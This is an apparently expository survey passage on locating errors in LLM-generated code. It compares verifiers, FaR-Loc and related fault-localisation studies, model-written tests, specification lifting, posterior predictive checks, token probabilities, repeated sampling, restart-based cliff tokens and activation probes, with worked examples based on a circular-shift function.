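A verifier needs no test inputs. It tries to prove that the result of the circular shift function meets the contract on each path through the code. On the path through line 5, the shift is smaller than the number of digits, so the contract requires the shifted string, which the function returns. On the path through line 4, the verifier can assume only that the shift is at least the number of digits. If the two are equal, reversing the digits can violate the contract, so the proof fails.

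The verifier then reports the condition it could not prove and the point in the program where that condition had to hold. Many verifiers also give a *counterexample*, input values that make the condition false. Here the verifier cannot prove the clause about shifts up to the number of digits at the return on line 4, and the counterexample could be x = 12 and shift = 2.

This report is better than a failed test's because it correctly identifies the broken clause. But it marks line 4 of the program, as Ochiai did. A verifier reports the location of the failed check, and it checks a postcondition where the function returns. The mistake could be anywhere earlier on the path.

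Conditions at intermediate points narrow down where the error is. Suppose the programmer writes `assert shift > len(s)` just before line 4, to record the only circumstance in which the function should reverse anything. Verification now fails at the assertion, and only lines 2 and 3 come before it. How precisely the error can be located therefore depends on how many such conditions someone has written, and any of them may be wrong. De Souza and colleagues describe Shapiro's early debugging method, which obtained the same information by asking a person whether each procedure's output was right. A contract on every procedure would make those checks automatic.

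A failed proof also doesn't establish that the program is wrong. The verifier may have run out of time, or it may need an intermediate fact that nobody has supplied. Running the program on the counterexample is a good way to find out, at least for a function this simple.

Language models can write the intermediate conditions too, and researchers have applied the idea to agents' runs as well as to programs. *SemLoc* (2026) has a model state what should be true at various points in the code and turns these statements into checks that run with the tests. On 809 real bugs, almost all the statements became working checks, and their violations distinguished tests that line coverage could not. The tests confirmed two thirds of the system's first answers, with a precision of 93.6 percent. The checks made it easier to know when to trust an answer, but the first answer was right only about as often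 as that of a language model given the same inputs without them.

### Language models with evidence of a failure

Ochiai uses only information about which lines ran, whereas a language model can also use the code, the test and the error message. Shi, Li and Chen built FaR-Loc to use this extra material (*Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework*, 2025) and tested it on 381 faults from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. For each fault, FaR-Loc tries to identify the faulty method (a function that belongs to a class).

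FaR-Loc first gives a language model the failing tests and their stack traces (the list of calls that were in progress when the program failed) and prompts it to describe briefly what the program is failing to do. A smaller model converts this description and every method the failing tests executed into vectors, and selects the 40 methods closest to the description. The language model then reads the code of these 40 methods and ranks them.

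The table shows the number of faults, out of 381, for which each system ranked a faulty method first, in its top three or in its top five. SoapFL and AutoFL are earlier language-model systems, and GRACE is a neural network trained on labelled faults. All three language-model systems used GPT-4.1 mini.

| System | First | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaR-Loc | 228 | 284 | 304 |
| AutoFL | 209 | 248 | 249 |
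| SoapFL | 199 | 250 | 255 |
| GRACE | 192 | 260 | 294 |
| Ochiai | 80 | 165 | 196 |

FaR-Loc's first guess was right for 60 percent of the faults, against 21 percent for Ochiai. The gap between FaR-Loc and GRACE nearly disappears when each gets five guesses, though GRACE needs labelled faults to train on. FaR-Loc's first guess was right for 54 of 61 faults in Lang but only 51 of 130 in Closure, where the search was much larger, with failing tests executing an average of 634 methods per bug.

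Most of the benefit came from having the model read the candidate methods. In separate runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the full system made 216 correct first guesses. This fell to 195 without the stack traces and to 135 without the final reading. The choice of model had little effect on which methods reached the shortlist but a large effect on the final ranking, where GPT-4o mini made only 180 correct first guesses. Newer models would probably do better than any of these.

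Once the faulty method is known, someone still has to find the faulty lines. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked four models to list those lines. The models were given a Java source file and, in some runs, a bug report written by a person, but no failing tests. An answer counted as an exact match only if it listed every faulty line and no others. Xiao and colleagues queried each model 13 times per bug and estimated the chance of at least one exact match in ten attempts.

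On 163 small programs with faults that people inserted, the chance was between 50 and 69 percent, depending on the model. On Defects4J it was between 3 and 6 percent from the source file alone, and between 12 and 24 percent with the bug report. Even an informal account of the failure multiplied the success rate by about three or four. The number of faulty lines mattered just as much. With a bug report, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 46 percent chance on files with one faulty line, and no exact matches on files with four or more.

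Exact match is a strict standard, and partial answers can still save a reviewer time. With the bug report, about 41 percent of the lines that Gemini 2.5 Flash named were faulty, and it found about a third of the faulty lines. Without the report, both figures were below 15 percent. Comparing these figures with FaR-Loc's can't show how much a failing test helps, because finding a method is much easier than listing exact lines. Both studies also used public bugs whose fixes may have been in the models' training data, a risk that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

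### When a model writes the tests

Newly generated code often has neither a failing test nor a bug report. A model can write tests from the prompt instead, but these may be wrong too. Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, checked such tests against reference solutions to programming-competition problems. On average, only about 60 to 73 percent of the tests were correct, depending on the model and the collection of problems. The four models were small or are now old, but capability is not the only problem, because a model that misreads the prompt when writing the program may make the same mistake when writing the tests.

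Suppose a model takes "if shift > number of digits" to include equality. It writes the faulty circular shift and then a test that expects "21" for (12, 2), which the function passes. If someone later submits a correct function, the test fails, and any method that relies on the test will search for a fault that does not exist. With the other two tests unchanged, Ochiai gives line 5 of the correct function a score of 0.71, the highest of any line, because (12, 2) now runs line 5 and fails.

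The risk is greater if the model has already seen the code. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code tended to repeat its faults. Their fault detection rate was 14 percent, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when the prompt contained the faulty code, only 2.98 percent of the generated tests exposed the bug by failing on the faulty code and passing on the fixed version. Reasoning models produced more tests that matched the buggy behaviour when they were shown faulty code, and more useful tests when they were shown the fixed code, apparently because they are better at working out what the given code does.

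Tools often discard generated tests that fail on the current program, on the assumption that the test is at fault. This can make the problem worse. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that it can remove the tests that expose a defect. In the running example, it would remove a correct test that expects "12" for (12, 2).

Generated tests can also reject correct code for reasons unrelated to the prompt's meaning. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) found that GPT-4o often wrote tests that compared whole objects when only one of their values mattered. Such a test can fail on a working program because two objects can both hold the right value and still count as different.

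Model-written contracts have the same weakness. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote some that described a program's faulty behaviour as its requirement. Human review seems to be an unreliable safeguard. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), whose title states its main finding, gives the example of a condition for a function that returns true or false. The condition checks nothing when the answer is false, so a developer who misses the gap leaves half of the intended behaviour untested.

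### Looking for the misread requirement

If an error probably comes from the model misreading the prompt, a monitor could look for the part it misread. Tian and Chen's system, Specine, tries to do this. One model call writes a program, and another writes tests from the prompt without seeing the program. If the program fails any of these tests or any examples supplied with the task, Specine treats the failure as a possible misreading.

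A further model call then receives only the program and writes the requirement it appears to satisfy, under fixed headings such as purpose, inputs and outputs. Tian and Chen call this *lifting* the specification. For the faulty circular shift, the lifted version might read "reverse the digits if the shift is at least the number of digits". Comparing it with the original prompt, which uses "greater than", would show which clause they disagree on and exactly how they differ.

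Specine makes this comparison and adds clarifications to the prompt, chosen from ten types that include an explained example, a restated purpose and a list of edge cases. It generates a new program from the clarified prompt and keeps the clarification if more tests pass, giving the supplied examples priority over the model-written tests. It repeats this up to ten times.

On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming-competition tasks, GPT-4o mini solved 34 percent when simply asked for a program, 49 percent with the best competing method and 56 percent with Specine. When Tian and Chen replaced Specine's lifting step with ordinary feedback from the failed tests, the figure fell to 52 percent. Removing the ten types of clarification had a larger effect, lowering it to 43 percent. Much of Specine's success may therefore come from making the prompt more detailed, whether or not the system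 has found the clause that the model misread. The experiments measure only whether the final program works, not whether Specine found the right clause.

Lifted text describes what the program does, which matches the model's interpretation of the prompt only if the code implements that interpretation correctly. A one-symbol slip in the code and a misreading of the prompt would produce the same lifted requirement. This hardly matters for finding the departure, since both errors violate the same clause, but a clearer prompt may not prevent a slip.

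Specine still depends on tests to decide whether anything is wrong. Tian and Chen examined 60 of its failures and attributed 23 to poor model-written tests, 25 to badly chosen or applied clarifications, and 12 to inaccurate lifting.

### Statistical errors in programs that run

Some programs contain errors that cause no visibly wrong output. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, studied *probabilistic programs*, which describe how data are assumed to have arisen and use an inference engine to estimate the unknown quantities. A program about daily counts of emergency calls might assume a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the real counts vary much more than that, the program will still run and return plausible numbers, but the uncertainty it reports will be far too small. Changing one word in the code can be enough to replace the Poisson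 with a negative binomial distribution, which allows extra variation.

Xu and colleagues gave nine models short task descriptions that did not hint at the right distribution, and collected 45 programs from each. Depending on the model, 74 to 100 percent of the programs ran. Among those that ran, the share that was statistically misspecified ranged from 15 percent for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 47 percent for the worst, GPT-4o mini. The unit tests caught none of these errors because the study defined a unit test as checking only that the program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape. A careful team would write stricter tests, but it would first have to know what to check.

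The study's alternative is to compare the fitted program with the data. Its central tool is the *posterior predictive check*, which uses the fitted program to simulate many new datasets and calculates some statistic T, such as the spread or the number of zeros, for each one. Let u be the share of simulated datasets in which T is at least as large as in the real data. The check calculates

p = min(u, 1 − u)

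and flags the program if p is below 0.01. Suppose the emergency calls average 4 a day with a standard deviation of 4. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, so practically none of the simulated datasets would be as spread out as the real one, and p would be close to zero. No single simulated day need look wrong, because the departure is in the distribution as a whole.

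The full calibration check also looks for signs of problems in the inference engine and measures how much probability the program assigns to held-out data. Xu and colleagues tested it on 200 programs with planted errors of 14 kinds. When it had a correct program to compare against, it caught 88 percent, with false alarms on 2 percent of correct programs. Without one, it caught 62 percent, or 78 percent if it could fit a small library of standard models for comparison.

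The check also gives the rough location of an error, because it provides clues to the error's type, and most types concern a particular part of the program, such as the assumed distribution of the data. For example, too few zeros in the simulated data suggest one type of error, and too little spread suggests another. A simple rule based on these signs identified the correct type out of seven in 61 percent of detected cases, and in 77 percent when two guesses were allowed. The confusions were mostly among three types that all made the simulated data vary too little.

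Feedback from the check helped models correct their programs, but telling them that the weak unit tests had passed was worse than giving them no test result. In 228 matched attempts to fix planted errors, models succeeded 46 percent of the time when told which aspect of the data the program failed to reproduce, 36 percent when told only that the program might be wrong, and 27 percent when told that all tests had passed. The last two figures differ significantly.

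The calibration check finds only errors that affect the statistics it calculates. It detected one type of planted error, which left the average and spread of the data roughly right, in just 26 percent of cases. If two programs make the same predictions from different causal assumptions, no check on their predictions can show which one is wrong.

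## Token probabilities, repeated samples and restarts

A monitor without a test or a contract may still learn something from token probabilities or from several answers to the same prompt. If someone knows the right final answer, restarting the model partway through a failed solution can show where its chances of success fell.

### The least likely token in a line

To score a line, a monitor has to combine its tokens' probabilities. Gros and Devanbu use the minimum, which was better calibrated than an average before scaling and about as well calibrated after it. An average tends to hide a single uncertain token. Suppose that on line 3 of the circular shift the model gave `>=` a probability of 0.55 and the other seven tokens probabilities of almost 1. The average is about 0.94, which looks safe, but the minimum is 0.55.

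Even so, the minimum is a poor guide to where the errors are. On code by GPT-4o, its line-level skill was −0.34, where 0 is the skill of always predicting the base rate, and Platt scaling raised it to only 0.03. The minimum was still somewhat informative, since a wrong line had a lower minimum than a correct one in 61 percent of comparisons. On code by Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a smaller open model, the figure was 55 percent, barely above chance.

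A low probability can mark a choice that doesn't matter. On line 2, the model has to name the string of digits. It might give `s` a probability of 0.35 and `digits` 0.30, and spread the rest over other names. Any of them would work, but line 2 would score 0.35 and look more suspicious than line 3. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, mention that the right token may also get a low probability because it is rare in the training data, as with unusual formatting. They tried giving more weight to doubtful tokens that strongly influenced the text after them, but the plain minimum worked better overall.

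A high probability can be misleading too. Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, found that token probabilities can fail to flag likely tokens that depend on an earlier unlikely one. For example, a model might give a low probability to the library it imports, then high probabilities to the calls to that library, even though they would all have to change if the library was wrong.

The minimum token probability is more useful for judging a whole answer. Lin and colleagues had 14 open models revise code to fix bugs, remove security weaknesses or respond to reviewers' comments. On the bug fixes, the distance between the scores of correct and incorrect revisions was 0.13 to 0.26 with the minimum, but only 0.01 to 0.03 for most models with an average over all tokens. Judging a whole answer is easier than localisation because a wrong revision only has to contain an unusually improbable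 token somewhere, not necessarily at the error.

On the reviewers' comments, the averages ranked the revisions better than the minimum did. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of acceptable answers. A warning that a cookie lacks its "Secure" setting has essentially one fix, but a reviewer's vague suggestion about the design can have many. A low probability may therefore only mean that the model had several good options.

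Other evidence on whole programs is less encouraging. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues) tested five uncertainty measures on three small code models. Average token uncertainty correlated only weakly with correctness, and using the measures to decide when to try again lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 configurations. Token probabilities may still be useful as data, and one system, FLARE, trains a model on them.

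### Several answers to the same prompt

Gros and Devanbu also tested a method that needs no access to probabilities. The model first writes its answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. It then writes five variants at temperature 0.8, where it sometimes picks less likely ones. A comparison tool lines up each variant with the original answer, and each token's score is the share of variants that keep it.

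Suppose that three of the five variants of the circular shift contain `>=`, two contain `>`, and everything else is the same. The score for `>=` is then 3/5, or 0.6, and every other token scores 1. Gros and Devanbu score a line by the average of its tokens, which they found better calibrated than comparing whole lines. With eight tokens, line 3 scores

(7 × 1 + 0.6) / 8 = 0.95

All the other lines score 1, so line 3 is the most suspicious.

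Harmless variation also causes trouble here. If the two variants with `>` also use the name `digits` for the string, line 2 falls to 0.93 and line 3 to 0.90. Line 3 still has the lowest score, but it no longer stands out.

Comparing complete answers solves the problem of tokens that are likely only because they follow an unlikely one. If two of the five variants import a different library, every call to the original library scores 0.6, however predictable the call was once the model had chosen that library.

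The table shows the line-level skill of both methods on GPT-4o's code after Platt scaling. MBPP+ contains short exercises, LiveCodeBench contains competition problems, and RepoCod contains functions from real GitHub projects.

| Problems | Lowest token probability | Five variants |
|---|---|---|
| All four collections | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MBPP+ | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.02 | 0.11 |
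| RepoCod | 0.04 | **0.19** |

The 0.19 on RepoCod, the most realistic of the four collections, was the best result of any method that Gros and Devanbu tried on it. They suggest that the models learned from GitHub code, so variation between samples is a good sign of where the models can and can't predict how such code should continue.

The method still needs some labelled examples for scaling. Without scaling, its skill was −0.13 on the pooled data and −2.55 on HumanEval+. GPT-4o solved most of the HumanEval+ problems, so the variants must often have differed from correct programs. The five extra answers also cost money, though the model can write them in parallel.

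Johnson and colleagues had earlier used repeated samples in R-U-SURE, a system with a more elaborate way of deciding what to flag. It treats each sample as a program the user might have wanted. It suggests the most likely of 31 samples and marks parts of it SURE or UNSURE, choosing the marks that would be most useful on average if the user wanted one of the samples.

In a simplified version that Johnson and colleagues use as an illustration, a token that the user keeps earns 1 point if the system marked it SURE and 0.7 if it marked it UNSURE. A token that the user has to delete costs 1 point if marked SURE but only 0.3 if marked UNSURE, because the warning makes it easier to catch. Let q be the share of samples that keep a token. Taken on its own, the token has an expected value of

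SURE: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

UNSURE: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

SURE is the better mark only if q is above 0.7. In the 3-of-5 case, marking `>=` as SURE is worth 0.2 points and marking it as UNSURE is worth 0.3, so the system would flag it.

The full system chooses all the marks together. It marks only complete pieces of syntax and applies a penalty for each new marked region, which favours merging neighbouring ones. It can also mark a gap where code may be missing. Finding the best combination takes between a second and a minute.

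Johnson and colleagues tested R-U-SURE on 45,000 pieces of code in four programming languages, using the code programmers had written as the reference. In predicting which tokens would need editing, R-U-SURE had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 72.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the best threshold on token probabilities. These figures partly measure agreement with the programmer's wording, because a suggestion that worked equally well but used different code would count as needing edits. R-U-SURE has the same limitation, since it compares the text of the samples rather than what the code does.

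### Errors that the model repeats every time

Repeated samples can expose an error only if the model sometimes avoids it. If the model has misread the exception in the prompt, all five variants may contain `>=`, in which case the token scores 1 and line 3 looks as safe as any other line.

More samples help when the model occasionally avoids the error. If each sample has a 90 percent chance of containing the wrong symbol, `>=`, all five variants will contain it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), but 31 samples will all contain it only 4 percent of the time. If the chance is 99 percent, 31 samples will all contain it 73 percent of the time. Token probabilities don't help here, because a token that the model almost always writes has a high probability. Johnson and colleagues state that their method assumes a well-calibrated model, whose samples reflect how likely users are to want each version.

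### Restarting from each point in a solution

A method that needs more computation starts from a solution to a problem whose final answer is known. Researchers cut the solution off after t tokens, have the model continue from there N times, and record the share of continuations, pₜ, that reach the right answer. This share estimates the model's chance of success from that point. Researchers can also measure it after each step instead of each token, which gives *Monte Carlo* step labels, named after the technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling.

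Suppose the success rates after the four steps of a solution are

0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3

The rate falls by 0.5 at step 3, so that is the obvious place to look for an error. In a longer solution, the rates might be

0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1

This solution's chance of success falls further overall, but no step lowers it much more than the others. Several small weaknesses may have added up, and choosing any one of them as the location of the departure would be arbitrary.

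Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, applied the method to every token of 1,610 solutions to mathematics problems, written by seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They ran 64 continuations from each position. Because such estimates are noisy, they count a drop as a *cliff* only if

pₜ₋₁ − pₜ > 0.1 + 1.645 × √( [pₜ₋₁(1 − pₜ₋₁) + pₜ(1 − pₜ)] / N )

The second term on the right allows for sampling noise. With 64 continuations, the drop from 0.8 to 0.3 is 0.5, well above the roughly 0.23 it needs to count as a cliff. No drop smaller than 0.18 can count, so the steady slide contains no cliffs.

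In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 3, 7 and 13. It wrote a 7 where the factorisation needed a 3, and its success rate collapsed at exactly that token. It gave the answer 22 instead of 25.

Ko and colleagues then restarted the failed solutions that contained a cliff, sampling new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60 percent of the time from just before the cliff and 23 percent of the time from just after it, so deleting one token and continuing from there recovered many of these solutions.

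However, a cliff may not be where the mistake is. In a competition problem that Qwen3-4B eventually solved, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but the arithmetic error was at neither. The rate recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. Of the solutions with at least one cliff, 32 percent still reached the right answer. Restarts measure what affects the outcome, so they are better suited to finding something like a decisive step than a first error.

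### Real drops and sampling noise

Some of the cliffs that Ko and colleagues report are probably noise. For Qwen3-8B, they class 47.9 percent as "deterministic", meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 99 percent. A large drop at such a token is not possible. Let π be the probability of the token that the model wrote, and q the average success rate after the tokens it could have written instead. The success rate before the token is a weighted average of the two possibilities:

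pₜ₋₁ = π pₜ + (1 − π) q

Rearranging gives the size of the drop:

pₜ₋₁ − pₜ = (1 − π)(q − pₜ) ≤ 1 − π

If π is above 0.99, the true drop is at most 0.01. A cliff requires a measured drop of at least 0.18, so nearly all of the measured drop at a deterministic cliff must come from chance variation between the two sets of 64 continuations. Even a strict threshold will produce some false alarms when applied to every token of 1,610 solutions.

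Ko and colleagues found that deterministic cliffs were more common in the larger models of both families they compared. They take this as a sign that larger models' errors are less often due to an unlucky draw, but a larger share of false alarms would produce the same pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, 53 percent of the cliffs were at tokens other than the most probable one. At these tokens, a real drop is possible and the sampling itself may have caused the error.

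The equation also shows that restarts, like repeated samples, miss errors that the model almost always makes. The success rate is already low before such an error, so there is no cliff where it occurs. Ko and colleagues found no cliffs in 30 failed solutions by Llama-3.2-1B to competition problems, where the rate stayed below 0.05 throughout.

### The cost of restarting, and the need for an answer

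Sampling N continuations from every position in a solution of T tokens generates about NT²/2 tokens, so doubling the solution's length quadruples the number of tokens generated. With 64 continuations per position, analysing a 500-token solution takes about 8 million tokens. The experiment by Ko and colleagues used 4,047 A100 processor-hours, or about two and a half per solution.

Restarting from fewer positions saves computation. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search for *pivotal tokens*, at which the success rate rises or falls sharply. The search compares the success rates at the two ends of a passage. If they differ by more than a threshold, it splits the passage and repeats the comparison on each part until it reaches single tokens. In a 500-token solution with one sharp drop and no other changes, the search restarts from about 11 positions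 instead of 500.

The search can miss a drop if the success rate recovers before the end of the passage, because the rates at the two ends are then similar. According to the report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the rate moves almost entirely in one direction. Ko and colleagues tested a simpler shortcut that compares the rates at every fourth token, and it found only 41 percent of their cliffs. Recoveries within the four tokens can explain the misses. Noise can too, because an estimate that is too low by chance at one token will usually appear to recover at the next.

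The equation above suggests a safer way to shorten a search for large drops, by skipping tokens that the model was almost certain to write. These made up between 64 and 78 percent of the text in the solutions that Ko and colleagues studied. Checking only the least likely tokens would be unwise. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability that the model's final answers changed there, and the slight correlation was positive.

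Restarts also require an oracle to decide which continuations succeeded. Researchers have one when they label old solutions for training or study known failures, but a monitor checking a new answer usually does not. If the right answer were already available, the monitor might not need to find the error.

*Forking Paths* partly avoids this requirement by recording the continuations' final answers without checking whether they are correct. If 80 percent of the continuations sampled before a certain token end in 25, and 80 percent of those sampled after it end in 22, the token changed the likely answer. A monitor can use this to find where the answer changed, but not to tell whether the change was a mistake.

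*Forking Fast* (2026) tries to get the same information from fewer continuations. Halving the noise by sampling alone takes four times as many continuations, so the method instead assumes that the mix of final answers stays flat or drifts very slowly over long stretches, broken by sudden changes. It uses this pattern to separate real changes from noise. The assumption fits a solution whose chance of success drops sharply once much better than one whose chance slides steadily from 0.8 to 0.1.

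## Probes that read a model's internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, using labelled examples of right and wrong output. It may catch an error that the model makes nearly every time, which repeated samples and restarts have trouble detecting. For example, if models often write `>=` when asked for "greater than", a probe could learn to flag that pattern, even when the model assigned the symbol a probability of 99 percent.

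### From activations to a probability

Gros and Devanbu begin by running finished code through a language model. They don't change the model or have it generate anything. For each token t, they take the activation vector hₜ from a layer halfway up the stack, and a learned matrix W reduces it to 32 numbers:

zₜ = W hₜ + b

To judge a line, the probe has to combine the vectors of its tokens. It uses *max pooling*, which takes the largest value in each of the 32 positions separately. For a set of tokens S, the value in position j is

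mⱼ = max over t in S of zₜ,ⱼ

Logistic regression then turns these 32 values into a probability that the set needs an edit:

p(S) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · m + c))

As a simplified example with two values per token, suppose three tokens on line 3 of the circular shift have the values (0.2, 0.1) for `shift`, (1.9, 0.3) for `>=` and (0.1, 0.8) for `len`. Pooling keeps the largest value in each position, 1.9 and 0.8. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and c = −4, the weighted sum is −0.75 and the probability is 0.32. Averaging the three tokens instead would give only 0.06, because the two harmless tokens dilute the suspicious one. Gros and Devanbu found that averaging made little difference to skill, perhaps because training can adjust W to suit either method.

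S can be a single token, a line or a whole solution, and the probe trains on all three at once. Its loss is the equally weighted sum of the errors at these three levels. In the version used for the main results, each error is a squared difference, as in the Brier score. The 1,368 solutions by GPT-4o contain about 152,000 tokens, so a modest number of programs provides many token labels. The language model does not change during training, so its activations need to be computed only once.

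The choice of layer had a small effect on skill, though the last layer, which is the most specialised in predicting the next token, was typically the worst. Gros and Devanbu also tried judging each token by the vector of the token before it, since the model predicts each token from the preceding position. This worked about as well as using the token's own vector.

### Reading code that another model wrote

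Gros and Devanbu fed GPT-4o's code to two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, one with half a billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

A probe can read the internal states of a model other than the one that wrote the code, because the error is in the text and a second model can process the same tokens. If the second model has learned enough about code, its vectors may encode that `>=` is an odd choice in that context, whichever model wrote it. The labels don't depend on which model the probe reads, because they record only which tokens the patch changed.

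A probe on the generating model's own activations may rely on activations recomputed by running the saved text through the model again. In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) ran saved answers back through the models that had generated them. The token probabilities differed slightly from those recorded during generation. The differences were statistically significant but probably too small to affect comparisons between probes.

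The table shows Gros and Devanbu's results on all four collections pooled together.

| Writer | Reader | Line skill before scaling | Line skill after scaling | Line AUC | Token skill after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.5B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

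On GPT-4o's code, both probes beat token probabilities (0.03 after scaling) and five repeated samples (0.13). Unlike the other two methods, the probes needed little scaling.

The writer mattered more than the size of the reader. In a search over many probe designs, the writer accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in average skill and the reader for about 19 percent. Results may have been better on Qwen's code because Qwen makes more frequent and possibly more obvious mistakes, as Gros and Devanbu suggest. Their other explanation, that the 7B reader was also the writer, fits less well because the 0.5B reader, a smaller model from the same family, did almost as well.

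### Code unlike the training examples

These pooled results come from probes trained on examples from every collection. Gros and Devanbu also trained probes on three collections and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the line-level skill after scaling.

| Collection left out of training | GPT-4o's code, 0.5B reader | GPT-4o's code, 7B reader | Qwen's code, 0.5B reader | Qwen's code, 7B reader |
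|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| MBPP+ | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| RepoCod | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

On RepoCod's GitHub functions, no probe had a skill above 0.08. The other three collections resemble one another, so a probe tested on one of them had usually been trained on similar data, but none of them resembles RepoCod.

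Part of the fall may come from the scoring. The second table compares each collection with its own base rate, so a probe can no longer gain skill by recognising the collection. Repeated samples offer a rough check on this effect because they involve no training on the collections. Their skill on GPT-4o's code showed no general fall when Gros and Devanbu scored the collections separately, so the change in scoring probably doesn't explain most of the drop for probes. However, a trained probe has more opportunity to exploit differences between collections.

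Even the low RepoCod figures depend on some of its labels, because Platt scaling was fitted to part of the dataset. Before scaling, the 0.5B reader had a skill of 0.06 on GPT-4o's repository code, and the 7B reader had a skill of −0.07.

A company that trained a probe on programming exercises and applied it to its own repository should expect results closer to these than to the pooled ones. It would need to label some of its own code first. The amount may be manageable, since the pooled training data included only about 200 RepoCod functions, but Gros and Devanbu's results don't establish how many are enough. Until the company has labelled that code, repeated sampling would be the better choice, since it had a skill of 0.19 on the same GPT-4o functions.

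### A wrong program or a hard problem

Predicting whether a whole program is wrong is easier than finding the error in it. Klassert trained probes on the last-layer activations of four open models to predict whether each model's own programs would pass their tests. On LiveCodeBench, the best probe for each model had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks depend heavily on software libraries, the range was 0.64 to 0.73 when the models received short instructions.

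The LiveCodeBench figures come from a simple probe, a standard classifier applied to a single token's vector. A network that processed the vectors of the entire program did worse. On a separate set of LiveCodeBench solutions by Qwen3-Coder, the probabilities from one such simple probe had a skill of 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the best of several methods that recalibrate the model's output probabilities.

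However, much of this success may not come from detecting errors in the code. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, probing the last token of the code gave an AUC of 0.90, but probing the first token of the answer already gave 0.86, when the model had processed the problem but written no code. At the first token, the probe is most likely relying on how hard the problem is. That helps in deciding which programs to check, but it can't show which line is wrong.

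Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this complication by comparing programs written for the same task. They run a model over pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and subtract one activation vector from the other. They find the direction in which these differences vary most, and score a new program's correctness by taking the dot product of its activation vector with this direction. On BigCodeBench tasks with one correct program and three incorrect ones, the correct program had the highest score in 50 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 27.5 percent for random choice.

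Problem difficulty can't explain this result, but style might partly explain it, because the correct programs were the benchmark's reference solutions and the incorrect ones came from language models. A second experiment reduces this worry because it used the scores to choose among several programs generated by the same model. On BigCodeBench, the best version of the method solved 51 percent more tasks than the model's direct answers did, while choosing at random solved 32.5 percent more.

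The direction did not transfer reliably to new tasks. When Ribeiro and colleagues derived it from MBPP+ instead of BigCodeBench, accuracy on BigCodeBench fell to between 26 and 48 percent. When they derived it from 20 artificial tasks, accuracy fell to 12 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder, well below chance. Yet with the same artificial tasks, Qwen reached 63 percent on HumanEval, slightly more than the 61 percent it reached with HumanEval's own examples. It would be hard to tell in advance whether a direction derived from one kind of code will work on another.

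Klassert's whole-program probes were more stable. When trained on BigCodeBench's short instructions and tested on LiveCodeBench, the probe for Qwen3-Coder had an AUC of 0.82, down from 0.90. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.73. Leaving out one application area of BigCodeBench, such as cryptography or networking, lowered the AUC by about 0.02 or less on average. If these probes partly measure problem difficulty, that would help explain their stability, since the model may represent difficulty similarly in any setting.

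### Finding the line

For localisation, Klassert labelled lines in much the same way as Gros and Devanbu. An auxiliary model repaired incorrect LiveCodeBench programs written by Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B. It had up to four attempts at each program, and Klassert kept the first repair that passed the tests. In a manual check of 100 programs, the labels matched the apparent location of the bug in nearly 90 percent. Some repairs, however, rewrote more code than necessary.

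Probes on a mixture of correct and incorrect programs had line-level AUCs between 0.72 and 0.76, well below the results for whole programs. Turning their scores into yes-or-no warnings was harder still. In Qwen3-Coder's programs, where 13.5 percent of lines were wrong, the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) at any threshold was 0.32. Flagging every line would score about 0.24.

The probes performed worst when errors were small. When Klassert excluded programs with more than three wrong lines, only 1.2 percent of the remaining lines written by Qwen3-Coder were wrong, and no probe had an F1 score above 0.09. The circular shift has one wrong symbol, so it would belong to this group.

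Results improved when the probes were trained and tested only on programs known to be wrong, with the best F1 score for Qwen3-Coder rising to 0.65. But 42 percent of the lines in these programs were wrong, so flagging every line would score about 0.59. The share of programs in which a wrong line ranked near the top is more informative, if compared with the share expected from a random ranking.

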